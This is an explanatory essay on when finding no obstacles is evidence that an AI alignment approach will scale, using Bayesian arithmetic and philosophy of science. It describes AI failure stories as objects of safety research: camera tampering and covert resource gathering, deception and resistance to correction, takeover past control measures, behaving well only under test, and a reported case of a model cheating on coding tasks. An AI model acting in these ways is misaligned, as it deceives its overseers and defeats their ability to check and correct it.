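# When the absence of known obstacles is evidence that an alignment approach will scale

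## The step from "no known obstacle" to "it will scale"

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Researchers can test a proposed safety approach only on existing systems, but many of the dangers that worry them would come from far more capable ones. They therefore want the approach to scale, which means that it keeps working on systems much more capable than those they tested it on.

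Nobody can check in advance whether an alignment approach will scale, but researchers can look for obstacles. An obstacle is a fact that would make the approach fail at the scale its designers have in mind, whether or not anyone knows of it yet. An approach has a clean record when a search for obstacles has so far found none that holds up. Supporters often cite a clean record as a reason to expect that an approach will scale.

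Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave the clearest statement of this reasoning in *My research methodology* (2021). He described his work as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He wanted an algorithm that performs about as well as ordinary training and for which nobody can tell a plausible story ending in "egregious misalignment", where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. A story can be plausible without being likely, and in a comment under the post he wrote that he treats a story as basically plausible until someone proves it implausible.

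### Proposing and breaking

Christiano's first example is training on human feedback. A system learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for plans whose videos would earn high ratings. In the failure story, the system has a better model of the world than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that no rater could notice, and a system with enough influence can tamper with the cameras. A faked scene can look better than any real future, so the search settles on a plan that covertly gathers resources and stages the fake. Christiano thought this pretty likely eventually but far from certain. It was enough for him that the story didn't contradict anything he knew about the world.

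The obvious repair is to help the raters. In iterated amplification, and in related proposals such as debate, developers train AI assistants to point out consequences a human evaluator would miss. Christiano's story of how this whole family of proposals could fail involves knowledge the assistants cannot reach. Suppose the system learns its model of the world from a great many videos by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The model also predicts events off screen, such as what code is running on a computer, and those predictions are economically valuable. But the process that found the model was much more complex than anything the finished AI can do while running, and nobody can break it into pieces for an assistant to handle. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors, but trusting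 it brings back the camera problem.

Imitative generalization is a response to that difficulty. It changes the training process to search for a model that a person can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, and use to predict the videos. The story in which it fails is more exotic. Suppose the best model describes the world in terms of atoms, and there is an easy way to read the video data directly from the simulated atoms. Facts about how atoms make up people or cameras would then complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search, which penalizes complexity, would leave them out. The person could predict the pixels very well but would be unable to tell whether anyone had tampered with the cameras.

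Christiano found this story inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the same difficulty returns if the model is merely lower-level than human concepts, or alien to them, so he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm. A reported obstacle therefore also has to survive scrutiny, and a first refutation of it may not hold.

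Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, presented the procedure as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a case in which it fails. The builder may object that the case is inconsistent, but not that it is improbable. They required strategies to work in the worst case because they feared that a strategy that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, without clear warning or time to develop another. If the breaker has no answer, the builder adds detail, since a concrete algorithm is easier to break than a vague one. They would implement and test only a precise algorithm that the breaker still could not break.

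In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for outside ideas on the same problem, Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it could describe a failure case for every training strategy it had thought of so far. The method defines what it would mean for a strategy to have no known failure case, but at that point no strategy had met that standard.

### The estimate and the reasons behind it

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that "looks like it works" at 25–50%. He meant a strategy for which researchers cannot come up with a plausible failure story. At best, he wrote in *My research methodology*, researchers would have persuasive arguments and several years of failed attempts to tell such a story, but no proof of safety, and experiments could still turn up unanticipated failures.

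In an interview with Daniel Filan the same year, Christiano gave roughly even odds to something slightly different, a nice algorithm that lets people do something like deep learning "without it killing everyone". His written estimate was for an algorithm that nobody can fault, and it takes a further argument to show that such an algorithm would work. He also told Filan that many colleagues, pessimists and optimists alike, disagreed with him even about the chance of finding an algorithm nobody can fault, because they expected the method to end in years of going around in circles. He thought he would pretty much know by the end of 2022 whether it was going anywhere.

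He described his grounds for the estimate as "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that, in a class of theoretical problems that covers almost all of mathematics and theoretical computer science, people can surprisingly often either solve the problem or develop a clear picture of why they can't. Cases like P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, seemed rare to him. So if no alignment algorithm could work in the worst case, researchers would have a good chance of learning why, for instance by identifying one hard case that defeats every proposal. He did not yet see any good reason to think alignment impossible, which made him a bit more optimistic.

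The form of this argument is sound. If researchers can usually find signs that an impossible problem is impossible, then finding none is some evidence that a problem can be solved. The strength of that evidence depends on whether alignment is the kind of problem where such signs are usually found. The main reason for doubt, which Christiano himself named, is that the problem statement is extremely imprecise. Mathematicians who fail to find a counterexample at least agree on what one would look like, whereas people playing the builder's game have to judge case by case whether a story is plausible and what an algorithm may assume about the world.

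His other reasons concern alignment and machine learning. The project had looked much harder to him ten years earlier. Modern machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and then scale well, so alignment might too. And egregious misalignment struck him as an avoidable mistake, like a serious security hole in software. One commenter objected that misalignment is the default result of optimizing for almost anything. Another answered that most conceivable bridge designs fall down too, yet it is safe to bet that a finished bridge will stand. The objector replied that the comparison requires someone to be able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall, and that nobody can do the equivalent in alignment. They were arguing about how confident to be before anyone looks for obstacles. A search that finds none can change people's confidence, but it can't settle how confident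 they should have been at the start.

Christiano's more recent figures concern other questions. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. ARC was by then seeking mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour. ARC also points its blog readers to a series by a former researcher, David Matolcsi, on several obstacles facing its programme.

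### Five standards of caution

Under *My research methodology* a commenter listed five standards that a developer might apply before accepting an alignment scheme:

1. Naive alignment: the developers can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment: they have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case alignment: they have tried hard and cannot think of any plausible way it could fail.
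4. Ordinary paranoia: they have tried hard and cannot think of any logically and physically possible way it could fail.
5. Security mindset: they meet the standard of ordinary paranoia and can also write out an explicit argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each highly likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI labs to stop at naive alignment and the better ones at typical-case alignment. The commenter classed Christiano's own method as worst-case alignment and that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about alignment, as security mindset. Christiano replied that worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia lie on a spectrum, because "plausible" has no sharp boundary and the most plausible remaining failure can become less plausible over time. He saw the explicit argument as a later stopping point in the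 same process. After searching for a failure story for a while without finding one, researchers can start asking why such stories seem impossible.

"We know of no obstacle" therefore means different things depending on who says it. Someone using the typical-case standard may know of a coherent failure story but have set it aside as unlikely, while under Christiano's standard, that story would be enough to reject the scheme.

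### Debate, interpretability and AI control

In debate, AI systems argue about the right answer to a question and a human judges between them. The arguments are meant to let the judge evaluate answers the judge could not have checked alone. Debate scales if honest answers keep winning when the debaters know far more than the judge, including things the debaters cannot easily break down into steps a person can follow.

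Interpretability research studies the computation inside a trained network to find out what the network has learned and why it produces a given output. In the camera example, a tool might show that a system is predicting a disaster just outside the frame. To scale, such tools would have to keep revealing the facts that matter in networks with trillions of parameters, and some of these networks may represent the world in concepts that people do not share.

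AI control is an attempt to get useful work out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy by limiting what they can do and monitoring them for attempts at harm. It scales as long as the safeguards hold against systems that try to defeat them. *Returning to ARC* lists two ways the safeguards could fail: models may become able to take over by means that humans can't prevent, and people may be unable to tell whether an AI assistant that raises an alarm has found a real threat.

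Christiano guessed in the same post there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI. He counts a method as broken down when nobody can use it to get competitive work from an AI system without the system taking over. He added that methods that could scale in principle may still fail because developers apply them badly.

### Three claims that sound alike

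An approach may have no known obstacle because nobody has looked for one. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there wasn't yet much reason to believe they faced "an insurmountable obstacle", but also that even some of the simplest approaches to their problem had not been thoroughly explored. Unexplored approaches are a good reason to keep working, but they aren't evidence of success, because an approach nobody has examined would have no known obstacles whether or not it would scale. A vague proposal can also lack known obstacles, since a breaker has little to attack until the builder supplies details.

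"No known obstacle" can also mean that people have looked and found nothing, which is a clean record in the strict sense. Christiano described a practical version of this to Filan. Researchers feed an AI system inputs that might provoke it into doing something catastrophic, in a setting where its outputs have no effect on the world. If they try for a really long time and find no such input, the system is less likely to meet one after release. Christiano did not think this was enough, because bad cases can be very hard to find. A system might behave badly in only one of every quadrillion decisions. He wanted to make the search as easy as possible by letting the researchers alter the network's neurons directly and giving them interpretability tools.

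The remaining possibility is that someone predicted a particular obstacle and it did not appear. The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso made this kind of argument in *Alignment will happen by default* (2025). According to the classic account of AI risk, heavy optimization should have produced models with alien goals and a great deal of reward hacking (earning a high score in training by cheating at the task). He saw far less reward hacking than he had expected, and no model that schemed in its written reasoning to take over the world. He concluded that current tools will probably be enough.

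When critics predict a failure that doesn't happen, that can be better evidence than an open-ended search that finds nothing, because the critics committed to the prediction in advance. But it counts only if they predicted the failure for systems like those observed. Garriga-Alonso considered the reply that models were still too weak to attempt a takeover, and answered that they were also too weak to hide such plans. Commenters disputed the observations themselves. One cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, despite instructions to report the problem instead. Developments over the following year also counted against his view. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that penalizing bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward and just try harder to avoid the penalty, and that the last few years of evidence had only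 made this look more likely.

### What a clean record depends on

When people have searched for obstacles and found none, the strength of that evidence depends on two things that the result alone does not reveal. The first is how likely the search was to find an obstacle if there was one. A few months of thought by an algorithm's inventors and a long attack by skilled opponents on a fully specified version may both find nothing, though the attack would usually be more likely to find an obstacle. The second is whether there were kinds of obstacle that no available method could have found, however long the search went on. Christiano effectively concedes that work on paper can miss some obstacles when he says that experiments may turn up unanticipated failures, and experiments on present systems may miss others.

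A result may also not carry over to larger scale. For example, a safeguard that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could pass every test until shortly before it stops working.

Finally, it matters how researchers have dealt with the obstacles they did meet. When every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano's method allows him to add an assumption about the world that makes alignment possible, and to discard any failure story that violates it. He does so openly, and some of the assumptions may well be true. But an approach can also have no known obstacles because researchers keep adding assumptions that rule them out.

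## How much a failed search should change belief

Suppose a researcher gives an approach a 30% chance of scaling, and a team then searches for obstacles and finds none. The researcher's confidence should rise by an amount that depends on the detection probability, d, which is the chance that the search would have found an obstacle if one existed.

Imagine 1,000 approaches that looked equally promising at the start. Of these, 300 will scale and the other 700 each have an obstacle. Assume for now that searchers never report an obstacle where there is none. If d is 0.5, they find the obstacle in 350 of the 700 flawed approaches and miss it in the other 350. That leaves 650 approaches with no reported obstacle, of which 300, or 46%, will scale.

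The same count works for any numbers. If p is the chance of scaling before the search, then after a clean record

chance of scaling = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

where (1 − p)(1 − d) is the share of all approaches that have an obstacle the search missed. This is a case of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The table gives the result for three starting points and three qualities of search.

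| Chance before the search | After a clean record, d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 30% | 32% | 46% | 81% |
| 70% | 72% | 82% | 96% |

A weak search hardly changes the probability of success, whatever the starting point. A clean record multiplies the odds of success by 1/(1 − d). This is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable a clean record is if the approach will scale than if it won't. The ratio is 1.1 when d is 0.1, 2 when d is 0.5 and 10 when d is 0.9. Most of the increase in the ratio therefore comes as d approaches 1. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 takes the ratio from 10 to 100, and raises the probability of success from 81% to 98% for an approach that started at 30%.

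Nobody has a pool of 1,000 comparable alignment approaches to count, so p is a matter of judgement.

### False alarms

Searchers also make mistakes in the other direction. They may accept an obstacle that would not in fact make the approach fail. Christiano caught a contradiction in one of his own failure stories, but other mistaken stories may go uncorrected. If f is the chance that a search condemns an approach that would have scaled, the formula becomes

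chance of scaling = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p = 0.3, d = 0.5 and f = 0.2, a clean record raises the chance of success to 41%, compared with 46% if there were no false alarms. If f equals d, good and bad approaches are equally likely to be rejected, so a clean record shouldn't change the estimate. False alarms also make an accepted obstacle weaker evidence of failure. With these numbers, a single accepted obstacle lowers the chance of success to 15%, rather than to zero.

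*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) used this formula to defend some arguments from ignorance, which infer that something is so because nobody has shown otherwise. It is reasonable, for example, to conclude that a drug is not toxic because no toxic effects appeared in proper tests. Textbooks class arguments of this form as fallacies, and a typical example is that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't. On Hahn and Oaksford's account, the two arguments differ in how likely the tests were to detect the thing in question, how often the tests give false alarms, and how plausible the conclusion was beforehand. Few people think any test could detect a ghost, and few thought ghosts likely to begin with. An earlier paper, *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004), described the textbook examples as weak rather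 than unsound.

So the argument "we searched for obstacles and found none" has a reasonable form, but its strength depends on how good the search was, just as the drug argument's strength depends on how good the toxicity test was. A toxicologist can check a test on substances already known to be poisonous. Alignment researchers can similarly plant known flaws for searchers to find, but they have no approaches known to have failed at superhuman scale on which to check their search.

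Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, explains when finding nothing counts as evidence, using the example of a cabin in the snow with no bear tracks around it. The lack of tracks is evidence that no bear has visited only if somebody looked for them. Even looking isn't enough if a friend at the cabin covers up any tracks that appear, because then the snow is clean whether or not a bear came by. An AI system that could recognize tests, and behaved well only during them, would have the same effect as the friend. However many trials testers ran, d would stay at zero for the behaviour they cared about.

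### Repeated searches

One weak search that finds no obstacle is little evidence that an approach will scale, but many such searches can add up. If searches are independent and each has probability d of finding an existing obstacle, each clean result multiplies the chance that they all missed it by (1 − d). Ten clean searches with d = 0.1 would raise the probability that an approach will scale from 30% to 55%. About 22 would match a single clean search with d = 0.9.

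Independence is a strong condition, though, because it requires that one team's failure to find an existing obstacle makes the next team no more likely to fail. Suppose instead that half of all obstacles are easy, with a 90% chance of being found in any one search, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is 50%, so a first clean search raises the probability that the approach will scale from 30% to 46%, as before. A second clean search raises it only to 51%, rather than the 63% given by independent searches with d = 0.5, because the obstacles that survive the first search are mostly hard ones, which the second is likely to miss too.

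The same arithmetic applies to uncertainty about the searchers. If they all use the same methods, and nobody knows whether those methods find 90% of obstacles or 10%, then each further search that finds nothing is partly evidence that the methods are poor. This may well be true of teams with the same training and the same list of concerns.

### The ceiling set by the blind share

In the extreme case, some obstacles are of a kind that no method in use can find. The blind share, c, is the chance that an obstacle, if there is one, is of this kind. However many searches people run, they can at best rule out everything except the blind share, so the chance of success can never pass

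p / (p + (1 − p)c)

For p = 0.3 and c = 0.3 the limit is 59%. If each search has a 50% chance of finding any obstacle outside the blind share, the first clean result raises the probability from 30% to 40%, the third to 53% and the fifth to 57%. After the tenth it is within a fraction of a point of the limit, so further searches would add almost nothing.

A failed search can raise confidence from 30% to 90% only if the blind share, c, is below 5%. Reaching 95% requires c to be about 2% or less. It is hard to see what could justify a figure that low for systems nobody has built yet. A researcher who claims 95% confidence must therefore either have started well above 30% or have some positive reason to think the approach will work, such as an argument that rules out whole classes of failure at once.

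The ceiling also means that, after enough clean searches, trying a new method is more useful than repeating the old ones. In the example with p and c both at 0.3, after three clean searches there is a 77% chance that any remaining obstacle is invisible to the methods used, and after ten the chance is above 99%. More searching by the same methods then adds almost no evidence. A new method that could expose half of the invisible obstacles would lower c to 0.15 and raise the ceiling from 59% to 74%.

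All these figures treat c as known. In practice people have to guess it, and the guess is about obstacles that by definition they have never found.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

This slogan seems to contradict the whole calculation. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, the philosopher of science Matthew Brewer traces its first known appearance in print to an 1895 geological dispute over whether glaciers or Danish pirates had brought certain foreign boulders to England. The geologist Thomas Sheppard used the phrase against the pirate theory and credited it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence when he denied that the sea had once covered Scotland, on the grounds that it would have left traces all over the country and had not.

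Bell was being consistent, since a flood on that scale would be hard to miss. The coelacanth, by contrast, was easy to miss. Scientists believed that this fish had died out in the Cretaceous because they knew of no later fossils, until someone caught a live one off South Africa in 1938.

Elliott Sober, another philosopher of science, argued that the slogan is false if taken literally. He relied on the Law of Likelihood, which says that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. His main example concerns whether two living species share an ancestor. A fossil intermediate in form between them is more likely to turn up if they do, so finding one favours common ancestry. Finding none is therefore more probable under separate ancestry, which makes it some evidence against a common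 ancestor.

A failed search may be very little evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an expedition has a one in 1,000 chance of finding an intermediate fossil if two species share an ancestor and a one in 10,000 chance if they don't. Finding one would favour common ancestry by a factor of ten, while finding none would favour separate ancestry by a factor of only about 1.0009. Sober thought the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" survives because people easily treat such a small difference as none.

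Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, agreed that finding nothing is evidence, but argued that it is usually not objective evidence, the kind whose weight scientists with different opinions can agree on. If an intermediate form never existed, an expedition will certainly find no fossil of it. If it did exist, the chance of finding nothing depends on where the animals lived, what ate them, whether any of them fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists will disagree about all of that. They can agree that finding nothing counts against the form's existence, but not on how much, so they cannot tell whether the form probably never existed or whether they haven't looked hard enough.

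A successful expedition doesn't have this problem. Nobody can find a fossil of a form that never existed, so a find shows that the form existed, however unlikely the find was. Strevens argued that when the question is common ancestry, the uncertain chances of fossilization and discovery are roughly the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio if someone finds a fossil. They don't cancel if nobody does, because the form may never have existed, may have left no fossil, or may have left one that the diggers missed.

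Alignment has the same asymmetry. Two colleagues might both give an approach a 30% chance of scaling, but one thinks the search had a 10% chance of finding an obstacle if one existed, and the other thinks it had a 90% chance. A confirmed obstacle would bring both of them to zero. If the search finds nothing, the first rises to 32% and the second to 81%, and they can't tell from that result alone who is right about the search.

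Strevens admitted that his reading of the slogan leads to the rather extreme doctrine that no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence that something doesn't exist unless the searchers have looked everywhere it could be. He was only interpreting the slogan, and thought it might go a little too far. He also holds that objectivity comes in degrees, which suggests the more moderate conclusion that a clean record becomes better evidence for everyone once something makes them agree about d. A measured detection rate would do more to produce that agreement than another search whose detection rate is unknown.

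### Well tested and probably true

The quality of the search is central to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo's theory of evidence. *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (Mayo, 2004) states that a result is a good indication that an error is absent if the test would very probably have detected the error if it were present, and did not. Mayo calls such a test severe. It isn't enough for the testers to have sincerely tried to find flaws, and this applies to alignment researchers who report that they "tried hard" to break a scheme.

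In a search for obstacles, a severe test is roughly one with a high d, and a blind share of 0.3 means that no set of existing tests can have a severity above 0.7. Unlike the Bayesians, Mayo doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses like "this approach will scale" unless those probabilities rest on real frequencies. She would report how well people have tested the claim instead of how likely it is to be true.

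How likely an approach is to work is different from how severely it has been tested. Someone who starts out 95% sure of an approach and finds no obstacles in a search with d = 0.05 is still about 95% sure afterwards, though the approach has barely been tested. If they start at 5% and the search has d = 0.95, they end up at about 51%, and the approach has passed a severe test. A developer deciding whether to rely on an approach needs to estimate how likely it is to work, so knowing the severity of the test isn't enough. But a probability of 95% doesn't show whether the confidence came from testing or was there from the start.

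Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, also argues that a likelihood ratio can make a poorly tested claim look strong. One of her examples compares the hypotheses that 90% of swans are white and that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the second, so the ratio in favour of the first is infinite. But the sighting does almost nothing to rule out 30%, 50% or any other figure, so it is a mistake to infer from the ratio that the first hypothesis is better supported than every alternative.

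Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment will happen by default, but even if his observations had held up, they would have counted against only one account of how alignment fails and left other possible failures untested. The updating formula avoids this mistake because its alternative to success is an obstacle of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought of. This makes d much harder to estimate, since people may know how well they searched for reward hacking without knowing how well they searched for every possible obstacle.

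Mayo's other complaint is about selection. Under the Law of Likelihood, only the probability of the actual result under each hypothesis matters, so it makes no difference whether researchers chose their hypothesis in advance or afterwards because it fitted. Mayo thinks the timing matters a great deal. Suppose a team invents 20 flawed alignment schemes and puts each through an independent search with d = 0.9. There is an 88% chance that at least one search finds no flaw. If the team then presents that scheme as having withstood a search with a 90% detection rate, the claim is true but misleading, because the team would probably have had such a scheme to present even if all 20 were bad.

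A Bayesian can reply that the other 19 failures should lower p below 30% from the start, because they suggest that schemes of this kind rarely work. That seems right, but people can only make this adjustment if they know about the failures. Anyone judging an algorithm that finally survives Christiano's method therefore needs to know how many earlier ones failed.

### Arguing from absence when a find was never likely

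Brewer objects that this kind of reasoning does not fit how geologists work. He calls it the Probabilistic View, on which absence is strong evidence only when people had good reason to expect a find. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when the Earth's plates began to move. Some rocks, such as blueschist, seem to form only where one plate slides beneath another, and apart from a few possible exceptions, geologists have found none older than about a billion years. The geologist Robert Stern took this as evidence that plate tectonics began only around then. But traces that old rarely survive, so on the Probabilistic View their absence should count for almost nothing.

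Brewer thinks Stern was right to argue from absence anyway, because the argument gave other geologists something to investigate. To defend it, Stern had to show that old blueschist would have survived if it had formed. He pointed out that erosion should affect different plate-tectonic rocks differently, yet their frequencies rise and fall together over time, which suggests that erosion has not erased the record. He later added that if rocks from before and after a period are well preserved, rocks from that period should be too. His critics had to explain the absence in some other way. Perhaps a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster and destroyed the blueschist, or perhaps plates moved without producing any. Geologists can study each of these possibilities, and might never have done so if they had dismissed the absence as uninformative.

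This is a good reason to pursue a hypothesis, but not to believe it. In *Ancient Plates and Pirate Anchors*, an essay on the same work, Brewer says that a hypothesis can be worth advancing even if it is likely to be false, and that he doesn't want to dismiss the Probabilistic View. Stern's arguments fit that view quite well. When he claimed that the rocks would have survived, he was arguing that d was higher than his critics supposed. If the Earth destroyed all its old blueschist, no amount of digging will turn any up, and the missing rocks are part of a blind share. Research into how rocks survive is a way to find out how large that share is.

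An alignment researcher can use a clean record in the same way, by asking what could have hidden an obstacle and then checking. The answers might justify a higher d or reveal a gap in the search. Brewer also says that scientists should act as if a hypothesis supported by absence is true, so that they can test the assumptions behind it. A geologist who acts on a false hypothesis mostly wastes time. An alignment researcher can do the same in a laboratory, but a developer who acts as if an approach will scale may deploy a system that depends on it. The probability that the approach will scale matters for that decision.

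## Few obstacles, or obstacles too hard to find

An alignment approach with no known obstacles may have none, or it may have some that the searchers were unlikely to find. Usually nobody knows how likely the search was to find an obstacle, so people have to use the same result to judge both the approach and the search. Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in physics, where supporters of some untested theories cite the lack of known rivals as evidence.

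### The No Alternatives Argument

String theory is an attempt to describe gravity and the other forces of nature in a single theory. Physicists have worked on it for decades without an experimental test, because its distinctive effects should appear only at energies far beyond present technology. Many of them trust it anyway, partly because long efforts to find an alternative have failed. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether such a failure can make a theory more likely to be right.

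It isn't evidence in the usual sense. String theory describes matter and forces, and does not predict that physicists will fail to invent a competitor. Dawid and his co-authors therefore connected the failure to the theory indirectly, through the number of alternatives that exist. If there are few, scientists are more likely to come up empty-handed, and the theory they already have is also more likely to be right. Their model has four variables:

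- whether the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations;
- the number of alternatives, which are rival theories that meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments;
- the difficulty of the problem, which also covers how clever the scientists are and what resources they have;
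- whether scientists have found an alternative.

The number of alternatives affects both the theory's chances and the outcome of the search, while the difficulty of the problem affects only the outcome of the search. The model rests on five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows how many alternatives there are, the failure to find one carries no further information about the theory.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
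3. Extra alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Extra alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. Scientists are unsure how many alternatives there are. For at least two of the numbers they consider possible, the smaller one makes both a failed search and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

Under these assumptions, failing to find an alternative always raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The proof is short. Let y_i be the probability that there are exactly i alternatives, w_j the probability that the problem has difficulty j, t_i the chance that the theory is adequate if there are i alternatives, and m_ij the chance that scientists miss all i of them at difficulty j. Then

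P(adequate and none found) − P(adequate) × P(none found) = ½ Σ w_j y_i y_k (t_i − t_k)(m_ij − m_kj)

where the sum runs over all values of i, j and k. The left side is positive exactly when a failed search makes the theory more probable. On the right, if i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, by assumptions 3 and 4. If i is larger than k, neither can be positive. The product of the two brackets is therefore never below zero, and assumption 5 ensures that it is sometimes above zero.

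Dawid and colleagues have two replies to the objection that infinitely many theories fit any set of data. First, they count two theories as one if they make the same predictions or differ only in the value of some parameter. Second, they prove a version of the theorem that allows for infinitely many alternatives, which holds for anyone who isn't certain that the number is infinite.

### When the problem may be too hard

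The theorem shows that a failed search supports the theory, but not by how much. In a post for Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger wrote that the theory's probability might rise substantially or only "a tiny little bit". A failed search also makes it more likely that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion could gain more support than the theory does. They found no general way to rule that out, because the comparison depends on people's starting probabilities and how they measure support.

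Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, went further and conceded that nobody can show the argument to be significant on its own. An observer who doubts that alternatives are few, and thinks it quite likely that scientists haven't been diligent or clever enough, will mostly take a failed search as a sign of the scientists' limitations.

Dawid's remedy is to look at the field's track record. Suppose earlier theories in the same field also lacked known rivals, and most of them passed once somebody could test them, as the theory behind the Higgs particle did. The scientists' limitations can't explain that success, because if they had been overlooking many good rivals, their theories would not have kept turning out right. A record like this makes it more believable that the field has few alternatives to find. Dawid adds that this indirect support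 is significant only where experiments have confirmed something else in the field, and that it has never been conclusive in any science.

The scientists must also have seriously looked for alternatives. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, note that physicists don't commonly develop rival theories for their own sake, and suggest that they may have to start doing so if they want to use the argument.

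### From rival theories to obstacles

In its current form, the No Alternatives Argument does not apply to alignment. If debate were the only proposal anyone could think of, that would be poor evidence that debate will scale. Dardashti and Hartmann point out that the argument assumes at least one adequate theory exists, and they consider this assumption harmless. It is reasonable in physics, since nature must behave in some way, but there may be no alignment approach that scales.

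The structure carries over better if obstacles take the place of rival theories, an adaptation that Dawid and his co-authors did not propose. The claim becomes that an approach will scale. The number of alternatives becomes the number of obstacles, the difficulty of the problem becomes the difficulty of finding them, and the failed search becomes a clean record. Assumption 4 then holds automatically, because an approach scales if and only if it has no obstacles.

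Suppose an approach has a 30% chance of having no obstacles and a 70% chance of having three. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard to search. Searchers have a 50% chance of finding each obstacle in an easy search and a 5% chance in a hard one. They find or miss each obstacle independently and raise no false alarms. If there are three obstacles, they will miss all of them 12.5% of the time when the search is easy and about 86% of the time when it is hard. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such cases.

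| | Cases | Clean records |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, easy to search | 150 | 150 |
| No obstacles, hard to search | 150 | 150 |
| Three obstacles, easy to search | 350 | 44 |
| Three obstacles, hard to search | 350 | 300 |

Of the 644 clean records, 300 belong to approaches with no obstacles, so a clean record raises the probability of no obstacles from 30% to 47%. But 450 of the 644 come from problems that are hard to search, so a clean record also raises the probability of a hard-to-search problem from 50% to 70%. An approach with a clean record is about as likely to have three hard-to-find obstacles as to have none.

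Which of the two conclusions has gained more depends on how the gain is measured. The probability of "hard to search" has risen by 20 percentage points and that of "no obstacles" by 17. But Dawid and his co-authors divide the new probability by the old one, and on that measure "no obstacles" has gained more, by a factor of 1.55 against 1.40. For someone deciding whether to rely on the approach, the remaining 53% chance of three obstacles matters more than this comparison.

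The result depends heavily on how likely people thought a hard search was beforehand. If they had put the chance of a hard search at 5% instead of 50%, a clean record would have raised the probability of "no obstacles" to 73%. If they had put it at 95%, that probability would have reached only 34%, and they would have become 98% sure that the search was hard.

Separate evidence about the difficulty of the search can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose the same people once examined another approach, just as easy or hard to search, that had three obstacles, and they found at least one. They would have had an 87.5% chance of doing so if the search was easy and a 14% chance if it was hard, so the odds that it is easy go from even to about six to one. If they then find no obstacles to the new approach, the probability that it has none rises to 65%, rather than 47%.

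This success can partly substitute for Dawid's track record, although his consists of theories that later passed their tests. The equivalent in alignment would be approaches that had no known obstacles and then worked on systems far more capable than people, and there are none yet. Searchers can point only to the flaws they have caught, which are also evidence against approaches in general. The failure cases that the Alignment Research Center found for its own training strategies suggested that its researchers were good at finding obstacles, but also that obstacles were common.

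### Objections to the argument

Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, draws attention to assumption 2, that the number of alternatives is independent of the complexity of the problem. The corresponding assumption about obstacles is doubtful, because a complicated alignment scheme has more places where something can go wrong and is also harder to inspect. Herzberg proves a more general version of the theorem that does not require assumption 2.

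If there are no false alarms, a clean record is still evidence that an approach has no obstacles even when the difficulty of the search depends on how many there are, but the strength of that evidence can change. Suppose the overall chance of a hard search is still 50%, but it is 65% for approaches with three obstacles and 15% for approaches with none. A clean record then raises the probability of "no obstacles" to 42%, instead of the 47% it reaches when the chance of a hard search is 50% for both.

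Assumptions 4 and 5 drew a more basic objection from van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*. He thinks the proof begs the question against an empiricist, someone who holds that only observations of the kind a theory predicts can support it. An empiricist could ask why a theory should be less likely to be right because it has more rivals that nobody has thought of. Dawid and his co-authors answer that scientists can't pick out the right theory with perfect reliability from those that fit the data, so they are more likely to have the right one if there are fewer to choose from.

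Van Basshuysen replies that scientists don't choose theories at random. Treating their choice of a theory as evidence for it is an argument from authority, which is already a form of non-empirical evidence. The scientists themselves could hardly treat their own belief in a theory as a reason to be more confident in it. Giving every possible theory the same probability wouldn't help either, because that makes sense only for someone with no reason to prefer one theory to another, and the scientists have reasons for preferring theirs.

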